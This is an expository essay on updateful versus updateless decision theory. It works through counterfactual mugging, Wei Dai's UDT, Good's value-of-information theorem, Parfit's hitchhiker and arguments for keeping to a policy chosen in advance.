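# When to Update and When to Keep to a Policy Chosen in Advance

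## Updating on what you learn and following a policy: the two methods

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. In the usual set-up, the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a number, called a utility, to how good each outcome is. It picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. Most agents also learn things before they act, and they can use what they learn in two ways. One is to update, which means revising the probabilities and picking the act that looks best by the revised ones. The other is to follow a policy, which means using the earlier probabilities to find the best plan for every situation the agent might meet, then carrying out the part that applies to the situation it is in. The two methods usually lead to the same act. When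 they don't, decision theorists disagree about which one a rational agent would follow.

### A coin that has already landed

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's choices and never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on what you do now.

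| | Pay when asked | Refuse when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads (probability ½) | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Coin lands tails (probability ½) | −$100 | $0 |
| Expected value before the toss | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Value once the coin has landed tails | −$100 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. But once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing.

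Nesov rules out two easy ways around the problem. You first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to prepare. With some warning, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refused Omega, which would have made paying $100 the cheaper option even after tails. In a postscript, Nesov adds that the coin would land the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Heads could have come up in the ordinary sense of "could", but you can't take comfort in the thought that a luckier counterpart is collecting the $10,000 in another world.

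### The vocabulary

The *prior* is the set of probabilities by which an agent judges its options before it takes some observation into account. Here it gives one half to heads and one half to tails. *Conditionalization* is the standard rule for revising a prior. On observing o, the agent replaces the probability of each hypothesis h with the probability of h given o:

P(h | o) = P(h and o) / P(o)

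Omega asks for money only after tails, so the probability of the request is ½, and so is the probability of tails together with the request. The probability of tails given the request is therefore 1. An agent that conditionalizes on the request is now certain of tails and no longer includes the $10,000 in its calculation.

A *branch* is one of the ways things might have gone, identified by what the agent observes in it. The term does not imply that the other branches exist somewhere. A judgement made before the observation is *ex ante*, and one made after it is *ex post*. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 ex ante and −$100 ex post.

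A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write it as a function π from observations to acts. They count memory as part of the observation, so if the agent remembers different things at two moments, those are two different observations. In Nesov's example you have a decision to make in only one branch, so there are two policies, to pay when asked and to refuse when asked. The number of policies grows quickly with the number of observations. With two possible acts at each of 20 observations, there are 2²⁰ policies, a little over a million.

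An agent is *updateful* if it chooses the act with the highest expected utility given everything it has observed. It is *updateless* if it chooses the act that belongs to the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior. An updateless agent doesn't need to have chosen its policy in advance. Even if it did not expect a visit from Omega, it can work out after the coin has landed which policy was best under its prior, and then act on that policy.

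These labels cut across an older dispute in the field. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best results, and it counts only what the act causes. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, so that an act can earn credit for being a sign of a good outcome that it does nothing to produce. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, set the two formulas side by side:

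causal: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

evidential: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]

U is utility, D is the decision, and "do" marks an act that the calculation treats as set from outside. The last term is the same in both formulas. Each calculation takes the observation as given, so both theories in their normal form are updateful, and both refuse Omega. MacDermott and colleagues build an updateless version of each by replacing the single decision with the agent's whole decision rule and deleting the observation.

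Both changes matter, but no longer conditioning on the observation accounts for most of the difference. Suppose an agent compares policies instead of single acts, but judges them by its probabilities after the toss. It is certain of tails, so the policy "pay when asked" has an expected value of −$100, and the agent still refuses. MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is somewhat difficult to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy and choosing an act give different results if the agent conditions on its observation in both cases.

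### Wei Dai's first rule

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) appeared five months after Nesov's post, according to the dates in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. The proposal was named updateless decision theory (UDT) only later.

Dai puts himself in the place of a computer program that has to decide what to output. The program, S, receives an input X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return some output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it, and S may be unsure which of several such worlds is the real one. For each possible Y, S estimates how those worlds would run if S answered X with Y. It weighs the results by their utility and returns the best Y. (The estimates rest on what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for an account of how to guess at computations one has not carried out.)

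S never crosses out the worlds that X rules out or rescales the probabilities of the rest. Often it doesn't need to. If a world never gives S the input X, and nothing in that world depends on how S would answer X, it runs the same way whatever S returns and cancels out of the comparison. But if a world never gives S the input X and contains someone who predicts how S would answer it, that world runs differently for different answers, so it stays in the comparison. The heads branch of Nesov's example is such a world.

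Dai writes the example out as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. An agent that pays ends with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses keeps its $100 either way, so the average gain from paying is again $4,950. Paying can still be better on average if Omega predicts imperfectly. If deciding to pay raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by δ, the gain from paying is 0.5 × 10,000 × δ − 0.5 × 100, which is positive when δ exceeds one percentage point.

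In the notation of Demski and colleagues, with π* for the agent's own policy, u for utility and E for an expectation under the prior, this rule (now UDT 1.0) reads:

π*(o) = the act a that maximizes E(u | π*(o) = a)

An agent following Dai's rule responds to an observation o with the act a that has the highest expected utility on the supposition that *its response to o is a*. An updateful agent makes the stronger supposition that o has happened and that it does a. Dai's supposition leaves open whether o happens, so it also has consequences in the heads branch, where nobody asks for $100 but Omega has predicted what the agent would say if asked.

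The formula can look circular because the agent seems to be conditioning on a fact about itself that is already true or false. Demski and colleagues answer that an agent that is still deliberating does not know the details of its own policy, so "my response to o is a" is an open possibility for it like any other.

Dai's theory also contains a second idea that is easy to confuse with updatelessness. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, separate the two. Updatelessness is the choice of a policy before conditioning on the observation. The second idea is that a decision fixes the output of the agent's algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, whether in an exact copy of the agent or in a predictor's model of it. This explains how an answer given after tails can bear on a prediction that Omega would have made after heads, but it does not determine which probabilities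 the agent should use to weigh the two branches. A theory can include either idea without the other, and MacDermott and colleagues describe theories of both kinds.

### Why a second rule was needed

UDT 1.0 picks one entry of the policy at a time. *UDT1.01*, a later series of posts on the theory, quotes Dai's explanation that he had at first assumed that choosing each output well would somehow produce the best overall strategy, because the theory accounts for the logical correlations between different instances of the same agent. Then he found an apparent counterexample.

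Demski and colleagues give a simple example of the problem. You offer an agent a red button and a green button, and explain that it will press twice, earning $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if the two presses differ. After the first press, you erase the agent's memory of it but not of your explanation. You then tell the agent that this is its second turn and ask it to press again.

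Pressing green twice is best. Suppose an agent on one of the two turns follows UDT 1.0. Let q be its prior probability that it presses green on the other turn, and assume for simplicity that its present choice tells it nothing about that one. Green is then worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so red is better whenever q is below one third. An agent with such a prior will press red on the first turn and, by the same reasoning, on the second, and will receive $5. It won't discover its mistake, because it did press red on the other turn, as it expected.

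If the agent were confident enough that both turns go the same way, it would compare $10 with $5 and press green. Dai had been relying on this correlation, but the rule does not supply it, and whether the agent has it depends on the prior. The failure also occurs only if the agent can tell its first turn from its second. Demski and colleagues point out that otherwise UDT 1.0 would choose green every time, because a single response to a single observation would govern both presses.

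Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole policy in one step:

π* = the policy π that maximizes E(u | π* = π)

In the button example there are four policies. Green on both turns is worth $10, red on both is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. The agent adopts the first policy and presses green on either turn, without using its guesses about its other self. McAllister (2011) describes the general algorithm in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Without using any input, the algorithm first calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best mapping, f*. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X). If it remembers f*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

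Having to compare whole policies in advance also makes UDT 1.1 hard to take seriously as a design for a working agent. With 20 possible observations and two acts available after each, version 1.0 compares two numbers when an observation arrives, while version 1.1 must compare about a million policies before any observation arrives. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build powerful agents that settle everything in one big computation, and they expect a realistic agent to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation. Version 1.0 has stayed in use despite its known fault because such an agent might more plausibly follow it.

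### What an updateless agent does with information

An "updateless" agent still uses what it sees. It follows a policy, which is a function of observations and can prescribe a different act for each one. The best policy usually comes close to doing that. The name can wrongly suggest that the agent ignores its observations or would prefer not to have them.

Dai's original post illustrates this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so confident mistakes greatly lower the score. Dai's algorithm never conditionalizes. It looks for the rule for turning past draws into stated probabilities that has the best average score over all the orders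 in which the balls could come out. That rule is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is what a textbook Bayesian would state. In Dai's sample run, the agent starts at 0.5, drops to 0.44 after one red ball and to 0.375 after a second, rises again when white balls appear, and states 0 once the fifth red ball is out. To an observer, it would appear to be learning. What it states after one sequence of draws has no effect on its score after another, so the best rule gives the best answer for each sequence.

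An agent that pays Omega also has no doubt about how the coin landed. Suppose that just after Omega's request, a bystander who has not seen the toss offers the agent an even bet of $100 on the result. The policy "If asked for money, bet on tails" wins $100 in the tails branch and changes nothing in the heads branch, where the offer never comes. Before the toss, this policy is worth $50, so an updateless agent bets on tails by the same rule that leads it to pay Omega.

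An agent that chooses among policies also has no general reason to avoid finding things out. If it can make a further observation for free, it gains new policies and keeps every old one, since it can still act the same way whatever it sees. The exception is when somebody else reacts to the fact that the agent knows something, or to how its acts depend on what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein also point out that an agent choosing among policies can always act as if it were conditioning on all its observations, because that is one of its available policies. An agent that conditions cannot always do the reverse.

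So an updateless agent uses the observation to select an entry in its policy, but it still judges the policy by its prior probabilities, and the best policy can depend heavily on them. In the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader imagined a second being, No-mega, who never asks for anything and gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega. A box contains No-mega with probability p, and otherwise it contains Omega with its coin. At Nesov's stakes, before the box opens, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × 4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × 10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Suppose the box opens to reveal Omega, the coin lands tails, and Omega asks for its $100. An updateless agent pays if its prior put p at 10% and refuses if its prior put p at 40%, even though in both cases it can see that No-mega is not there.

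Nesov's calculation leaves out No-mega. The figure of $4,950 is right for someone who already knows that Omega exists, keeps its word and has made this particular offer, but who doesn't yet know how the coin fell. Reasoning this way means updating on meeting Omega, then stopping just before the toss. That may be the right place to stop, but nothing in the definition of a policy favors it over an earlier or later one. This leaves open which information should change the probabilities an agent uses to judge its policies, and which should only select an entry in the policy.

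## When updating and the best policy recommend the same act

An agent can usually update its probabilities on an observation and still act exactly like an agent that only uses the observation to look up an act in its policy. Some short algebra shows when the two methods agree and what makes them diverge.

### Splitting a policy's value by observation

Suppose an agent will make exactly one observation from a known list, and then act. Under the prior, the value of a policy π is a sum with one term for each observation o on the list:

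E(u | π) = Σ p(o | π) × E(u | π, o)

Each term is the probability of a branch times the expected utility in that branch. In general, both factors can depend on the whole policy. But suppose that the act the policy assigns to o has no effect on the payoffs in any other branch or on the probability of any branch, and that the same holds for every o. Then p(o | π) is just p(o), the payoff in a branch depends only on the act chosen there, and the sum becomes:

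E(u | π) = Σ p(o) × E(u | o, π(o))

Every act now appears in a single term, so the agent can maximize the sum one term at a time. For each o, it picks the act a with the highest E(u | o, a). The factor p(o) scales the value of every act at o equally, so it can't change which one is best. But picking the act with the highest expected utility given o is the updateful rule, so the best policy consists of the acts that an updateful agent would choose anyway. (An observation with prior probability zero falls outside the result. Its term vanishes whatever the act, and conditionalizing on it would mean dividing by zero.)

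Demski and colleagues use this decomposition to explain why an updateless agent often behaves like an updateful one. They credit Wei Dai with a similar observation in *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* (2009), which he posted three months after his original proposal.

*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, describes a bet in which the terms separate. You can bet $1 at even odds that a horse called Red Rum will win, and you can hear a tipster's forecast before you decide. Suppose the tipster forecasts a win half the time. Red Rum wins 70% of the time after a forecast of a win and 20% of the time after a forecast of a loss.

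| Policy | Term for "forecast: win" | Term for "forecast: loss" | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | +$0.20 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 |
| Never bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet only after a forecast of a win | +$0.20 | $0 | +$0.20 |
| Bet only after a forecast of a loss | $0 | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |

The best policy is to bet on Red Rum only after the tipster forecasts a win. An updateful agent does the same, since it gives Red Rum a 70% chance of winning after that forecast and a 20% chance after a forecast of a loss. The two agree because neither the horse nor the tipster reacts to what the agent would have done on hearing the other forecast.

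Economists have studied the same agreement as a relation between preferences at different times. An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices carry out the plan it adopted earlier. Galanis calls an agent's later preferences consequentialist if they don't depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen, a sense that has little to do with ethics. In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002) proved how dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating are related. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for updating by Bayes' rule. If they are right, the main reason to update is that updating carries out the best plan, and that reason no longer applies where the terms of the sum don't separate.

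### Payoffs and probabilities in other branches

In the counterfactual mugging, the coin alone determines whether Omega asks for money, so each branch has a probability of one half under any policy. Your answer affects whether you receive the $10,000 after heads, but an agent that updates on the request ignores that payoff.

Dependence of this kind doesn't always make the two methods disagree. If Omega offered only $50 after heads, the expected value of a policy of paying would be −$25 before the toss, so the best policy would be to refuse, as an updateful agent does. The methods recommend different acts only when an act's probability-weighted effects elsewhere outweigh those in the agent's own branch.

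Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves the probabilities of the branches instead. You are stranded in a desert with no cash. A driver will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 after you arrive, but he can't make you pay once you are there. Suppose your life is worth $1,000,000 to you and the driver judges correctly 99% of the time, both for people who would pay and for people who wouldn't.

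| | Reach town | Stay in the desert | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on arrival | 99% × $999,000 | 1% × $0 | $989,010 |
| Refuse on arrival | 1% × $1,000,000 | 99% × $0 | $10,000 |

In town, an updateful agent compares $999,000 if it pays with $1,000,000 if it doesn't, and keeps its money. Even an evidential decision theorist does this, because it already knows the driver stopped and paying would give it no further evidence of that.

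The payoff in the desert is zero under both policies, but a policy of paying has a higher expected payoff because it raises the probability of reaching town from 1% to 99%. Conditioning on arrival sets that probability to 1 for both options, which removes this difference from the comparison. At these stakes, paying is the better policy as long as the driver judges correctly more than about 50.03% of the time.

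Whether a policy affects payoffs or probabilities can depend on how you list the observations. In the counterfactual mugging, suppose you count "Omega gives me $10,000" and "Omega gives me nothing" as separate observations after heads. A policy of paying then also affects the probabilities of branches, because it raises the probability of the $10,000 observation from zero to one half. An agent therefore has to check both conditions against the same list of observations.

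The branch probabilities can also differ between policies that have no causal effect on them. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to get a certain diagnosis and also more likely to refuse treatment for it. Then p(diagnosis | policy) is higher for a policy of refusing. Demski and colleagues condition on the policy, so their formula includes this difference. A causal version of the calculation would leave it out, because changing your policy would not change your genes.

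### Good's theorem

A well-known result on the value of information also depends on the separation of terms. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it decides. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms finds a form of the theorem in L. J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and a sketch of a version in two unpublished pages Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

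Write e for the possible results of the observation. The two options are worth:

deciding now: max over a of [ Σ p(e) × E(u | a, e) ]

observing first: Σ p(e) × [ max over a of E(u | a, e) ]

An agent that observes before deciding can choose a different act for each result, instead of one act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow compare this with a government that can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that works best there. The second scheme does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well in total. Observing first is strictly better unless a single act is among the best for every possible result. In the Red Rum example, the best option without the forecast is not to bet, which is worth nothing, while listening to the forecast first is worth $0.20.

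Good's theorem is nearly trivial for an agent that chooses among policies, because it can always choose a policy that ignores what it sees. An updateful agent can't rely on that, since after looking it will do whatever seems best at that point. The theorem shows that it can still expect to do at least as well as it would without looking. Under Good's premises, the act that seems best after the observation is also the one the best policy prescribes.

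Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. The agent must calculate as Savage does, using states of the world whose probabilities don't depend on which act it is considering. The observation must not affect those states in any way that matters, and it must leave equivalent acts available. Skyrms mentions an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize on the result and then choose the best act. Skyrms's example of someone who can't be certain of this is a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes.

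The counterfactual mugging violates the premise that observing doesn't change the states. Suppose Omega lets you choose between giving a binding answer before the toss and waiting to see the result. A binding promise to pay has an expected value of $4,950. If you are updateful and you wait, you will refuse to pay after tails. Omega will predict this, so the game will be worth nothing to you. The information is free, but accepting it changes Omega's prediction. The hitchhiker has a similar problem. He could expect $989,010 if he could authorize the payment from the desert, before the driver decided whether to stop, but only $10,000 if he leaves the decision until he is in town. Game theorists have long known that information can harm a player in this way when other players know that she has it.

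If the prediction already exists when you decide whether to look, looking can't affect it. The theorem can still fail if its premise about how the agent calculates is false. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which you may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a test predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the test is right 90% of the time. An evidential decision theorist who chooses without looking takes only the opaque box and expects $900,000. Now the experimenter offers a free look inside it, and warns that the test is just as accurate for people who accept. The evidential decision theorist would take both boxes whatever he saw, so accepting leaves him with an expected $101,000. He should decline the free look and be willing to pay up to $799,000 to avoid it. A causal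 decision theorist takes both boxes either way and has no reason to avoid looking.

Good's theorem can also fail without a predictor. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. You can read it at a glance only to within one place, so if the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so you think the hand is probably at an even number when it is at an odd one, and vice versa. Suppose you can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the number is even, or one that pays $1 if it is odd, and each costs 60 cents. Without looking you would buy neither, but after any glance you would buy the losing one.

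The evidence "52, 53 or 54" arises only when the hand is at 53. If you knew this was your evidence, you could work out where the hand was and buy the winning ticket. On Ahmed and Salow's account you don't know this, because a glance can give you evidence without telling you exactly what that evidence is. The sum over observations has the same weakness. It counts mutually exclusive observations, and it matches updating only if the agent conditions on having made this observation rather than another. A critic can reply that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow answer that this is far from obvious, and that a supposed platitude such as "look before you leap" should not depend on it. They would replace the platitude with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and to look only when looking is a way to do that. This advice amounts to preferring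 some policies to others, without assuming that gathering information and updating on it will always carry out the policy you prefer.

When its premises hold, though, the theorem covers much more than clear-cut observations. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extended it to evidence that makes a proposition more or less probable without settling it. Skyrms then dropped every assumption about how the agent learns, so that it might even change its mind just by thinking. He requires only that the agent now trust the probabilities it will have later. For example, its current probability for a claim, supposing that it will later give the claim 80%, must be 80%. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem does not extend to agents whose beliefs are too imprecise for single probabilities.

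### A coin of unknown bias

An agent may have good reason to update on some of what it has seen and not on the rest. Demski and colleagues show this with a variant of the counterfactual mugging that has smaller stakes than Nesov's and swaps the sides of the coin. Omega asks you for $10 after heads. After tails, it gives you $100 if you would have handed over the $10 after heads. The coin may be biased, and at first you consider every bias equally likely, from always tails to always heads. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets you watch some demonstration flips.

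In Version A, Omega considers only what you would do after the flips you actually saw. Let h be the chance of heads given those flips. Judged after the flips but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$100 × (1 − h) − $10 × h = $100 − $110 × h

This is positive if h is below 10/11, or about 91%. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the chance of heads after k heads in n flips is (k + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. After eight heads in eight flips, h is 9/10 and paying is worth $1. After nine in nine, h is 10/11 and you are indifferent. After ten in ten, h is 11/12 and paying is worth −$0.83, so refusing is better.

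The best policy in Version A updates on the demonstration flips but not on the toss itself, since otherwise you would never pay. You can see why by applying the decomposition to the demonstration flips first. Your policy doesn't affect how those flips come out, and what you would do after one sequence doesn't affect what Omega pays after another. So the sum separates into one part for each sequence, and you can maximize each part alone. Within each part, you still have to consider the heads and tails branches together, because what Omega pays after tails depends on what you would do after heads.

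In Version B, Omega works out the total probability that you would pay, taking into account all the flips you might have seen, and gives you $100 after tails with that probability. Demski and colleagues conclude that you should always pay and that the flips are irrelevant. To check this, let f(e) be 1 if your policy pays after the sequence e and 0 if it refuses, and let w(e) be the weight that Omega gives to e in its average. The toss has an even chance of landing heads, because the average bias is fair. The value of a policy before any flips is therefore

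½ × 100 × Σ w(e) f(e) − ½ × 10 × Σ p(e | heads) f(e)

or, with the terms for each sequence collected together,

Σ f(e) × [ 50 w(e) − 5 p(e | heads) ]

Paying after e is a good idea if the bracket is positive. You have to decide only after heads, so Omega would naturally weight each sequence by its probability given heads. The bracket is then 45 × p(e | heads), which is positive for every sequence that can occur. The best policy is to always pay, which is worth $45, the same as with a coin known to be fair.

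Consider the case where you have seen ten heads in ten flips. If the official toss lands heads, the probability that you saw ten heads beforehand is 1/6. Being willing to pay in that situation therefore adds 1/6 to the probability that Omega pays you after tails. Before any flips, the expected benefit of this willingness is ½ × $100 × 1/6, about $8.33, and the expected cost is ½ × $10 × 1/6, about $0.83, for a net gain of $7.50. Most of that gain comes from branches in which you saw something other than ten heads. In Version A, the same willingness can earn you money only if the coin lands heads ten times and then tails.

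The result depends on how Omega weights the sequences, and "total probability" could mean more than one thing.

| Omega weights each sequence by its | Value of paying after e, before any flips | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| probability given heads | p(e given heads) × $45 | Always pay |
| overall probability | p(e) × ($50 − $10 × h) | Always pay |
| probability given tails | p(e) × ($100 − $110 × h) | Pay if h is below 10/11 |

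The value of paying is independent of the demonstration flips only if the weights are the probabilities given heads. With overall probabilities, the best policy is always to pay at these stakes, but the value of paying varies with h, so the flips would matter at other stakes. For example, if Omega offered $15 instead of $100, you should refuse whenever h was above 75%. With probabilities given tails, the best policy is the same as in Version A, even though Omega never looks at which flips you saw.

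### Which facts to update on

Demski and colleagues conclude from the two versions that an agent should update on a fact when whatever responds to its policy has also taken that fact into account. You should update on the demonstration flips in Version A, where Omega takes them into account when it asks what you would have done, but not in Version B, where it doesn't. If nothing responds to the policy, as with Red Rum, the agent can update on everything. The hitchhiker should not update on having reached town, because the driver has to judge him before either of them knows whether he will get there.

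The criterion also helps with No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused Omega. No-mega acts in the branch where the box doesn't contain Omega, so its response can't take Omega's presence into account. An agent that gives No-mega a substantial prior probability therefore has a reason not to update when the box opens and Omega appears. If the agent is sure that nothing like No-mega exists, it can safely update on meeting Omega, as in Nesov's calculation.

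Demski and colleagues say that the best policy updates on information *exactly* when Omega's reasoning does. This is slightly too strong, because in the last row of the table, updating on the flips is best even though Omega ignores which ones you saw. The criterion is a useful summary of the algebra, but an agent that needs to be certain has to check whether the terms of the sum separate.

To apply either test, an agent must know what in its surroundings responds to its policy, what information each response uses, and how the response combines that information. It must also estimate how accurate the predictions are and how much is at stake in branches that it now knows did not happen. An agent that has conditionalized and discarded its prior can't weigh those stakes, because it gives those branches a probability of zero. The calculation also depends on the agent's own expectations, so an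 agent that wrongly believes a predictor is rewarding it in another branch will give something up for a reward that doesn't exist.

An agent sometimes doesn't know whether a response takes a fact into account. Suppose you have seen ten heads in ten flips, the official toss lands heads, and you can't tell whether Omega is playing Version A or Version B with weights given heads. Judged before any flips, being willing to pay here loses about 7.6 cents in Version A and gains $7.50 in Version B. If the flips are no evidence about which version Omega is playing, you should pay whenever the probability of Version B is above 1%.

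## Arguments for keeping to the policy

The case for keeping to the policy rests on problems where the two methods disagree and an updateful agent can expect to end up poorer, such as the counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker. Defenders of keeping to the policy appeal to its value before the observation, to the idea that rational agents carry out their plans, and to what an updateful agent would do if it could rewrite itself.

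### The value of the policy before the toss

The most direct argument has two premises:

1. Under the prior, a policy of paying Omega has a higher expected utility than a policy of refusing.
2. A rational agent does what the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior prescribes.

If both premises are true, a rational agent pays. The first only restates the calculation that gave $4,950. The second is the definition of updatelessness used as a standard of rationality, so it needs an argument to support it.

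The usual reason is that agents who meet this standard do better on average. Suppose 1,000 people each meet Omega once, and the coin lands heads for exactly half of them. If they are all payers, 500 people receive $10,000 and 500 hand over $100, for a total gain of $4,950,000. If they all refuse, the total is zero. An updateful agent can accept these totals but object that only the people whose coin landed tails have a decision to make, and among them refusers are $100 better off than payers.

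Demski and colleagues liken UDT to a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of all your possible selves and accepts a loss to one for a larger gain to another. The comparison explains UDT's appeal, but a critic can object that taxing one person to help another leaves somebody better off, whereas nobody has the $10,000 after the coin lands tails.

An example from Parfit separates the value of a disposition from the rationality of the acts it leads to. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. The police are about 15 minutes away, and Moe realizes that the robber will probably kill the whole family even if he obeys, to stop them from describing the getaway car. So Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He reels about the room and tells the robber to go ahead and kill the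 children, because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best move is to leave. Moe was rational to take the drug, but it is natural to call what he did under its influence irrational, even though it saved his family. Similarly, you might have an excellent reason to become someone who pays Omega, and paying could still be a mistake.

The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that an act is rational if it comes from the method of deliberation that best serves the agent's concerns, even if another act would be better at the time. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers to pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and you may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty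 for backing out. If you always choose the best act at the time, you will have no reason to drink tomorrow afternoon. You know this tonight, so you can't form the intention, and you don't get paid. People who stick to plans that they did well to adopt can form the intention and collect the million. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that it is rational to drink the toxin.

Many philosophers find that conclusion absurd and count it against the theory. But even if Gauthier and McClennen are right about the toxin, their reply does not obviously cover Omega. The person who drinks the toxin ends up with $1 million and a day of illness, which is better than never having made the plan. The hitchhiker who pays his driver also gains, since he is alive in town and would otherwise probably be in the desert. But a person who pays Omega after tails is $100 worse off than if he had always been disposed to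 refuse, because his plan turned out badly despite its good prospects. A threat of nuclear retaliation can turn out badly in the same way. It is worth making if it deters an attack, but carrying it out after an attack only adds to the damage. To defend paying in cases like these, you have to judge a method of deliberation by the results expected before the bad news. A critic will ask why an agent that has heard the news should still judge it that way.

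One argument for keeping to the policy is that we expect people who lose bets to do the same. Someone who bets on a coin agrees to pay after one result in return for being paid after the other. Most people think he should pay if he loses, even though paying then gets him nothing. But a bettor has also made a promise, and he may want people to bet with him again. Nesov's version of the problem excludes both of these reasons for paying.

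Another argument is that paying is the best act even after the observation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine to what extent causal decision theory can justify the policy chosen in advance if the agent is unsure who or where it is. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by running a simulation of you. For all you know, you are the simulation, in which case taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If you give each possibility a probability of one half, taking one box is better than taking two by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. The same reasoning applies to the counterfactual mugging. If Omega makes its prediction after heads by simulating you, the simulated you also hears the request, so you can no longer infer from the request that the coin landed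 tails. With even odds, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss.

This works only if the agent divides its credence in the right way. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. After tails, it simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. You therefore make one choice after heads and two after tails, one of them as a simulation. "Halfing" gives each result of the toss a probability of 1/2, so you are the simulation with probability 1/4. "Thirding" gives each of the three choices equal weight, so you are the simulation with probability 1/3.

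Whether you use thirding or halfing can change what you do. If the transparent box holds $400,000 instead of $1,000, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $650,000. A causal decision theorist who uses thirding calculates that taking one box is worth about $67,000 more than taking both (1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000), and so takes one box, which is also the better policy. One who uses halfing calculates that taking one box is worth $50,000 less (1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000), and so takes both.

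Cooper and colleagues prove that, with a generalized form of thirding, causal decision theory permits the best policy whenever the predictor's behavior varies smoothly with the agent's policy. It may also permit worse policies. If the predictor's behavior can jump abruptly, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs about who you are make causal decision theory agree with the best policy. So an updateful agent can sometimes reach the updateless answer by its own methods, but it is not guaranteed to.

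### Carrying out earlier plans

Another argument for paying Omega appeals to dynamic consistency:

1. Before the toss, the best plan is to pay if the coin lands tails.
2. A rational agent's later choices carry out the best plan it could have adopted earlier.
3. An agent that updates on Omega's request refuses to pay.

If these claims are all true, an updateful agent is not rational. But the argument depends on the assumption that such an agent can adopt the plan "pay after tails". Decision theorists disagree about which plans an agent can adopt when it knows it will later want to do something else.

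The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* introduces the disagreement with the story of Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens on his way home. He would most like to hear them while untied and then sail on, but he knows that if he hears them untied, he will want to stay on their island forever. A *naive* chooser assumes that it can follow any path through its future choices, so a naive Ulysses leaves himself untied and never gets home. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want at each later point and plans around it, so a sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast. The economist Robert Strotz drew this distinction in 1955. McClennen later defended a third approach, *resolute* choice, in which the agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it.

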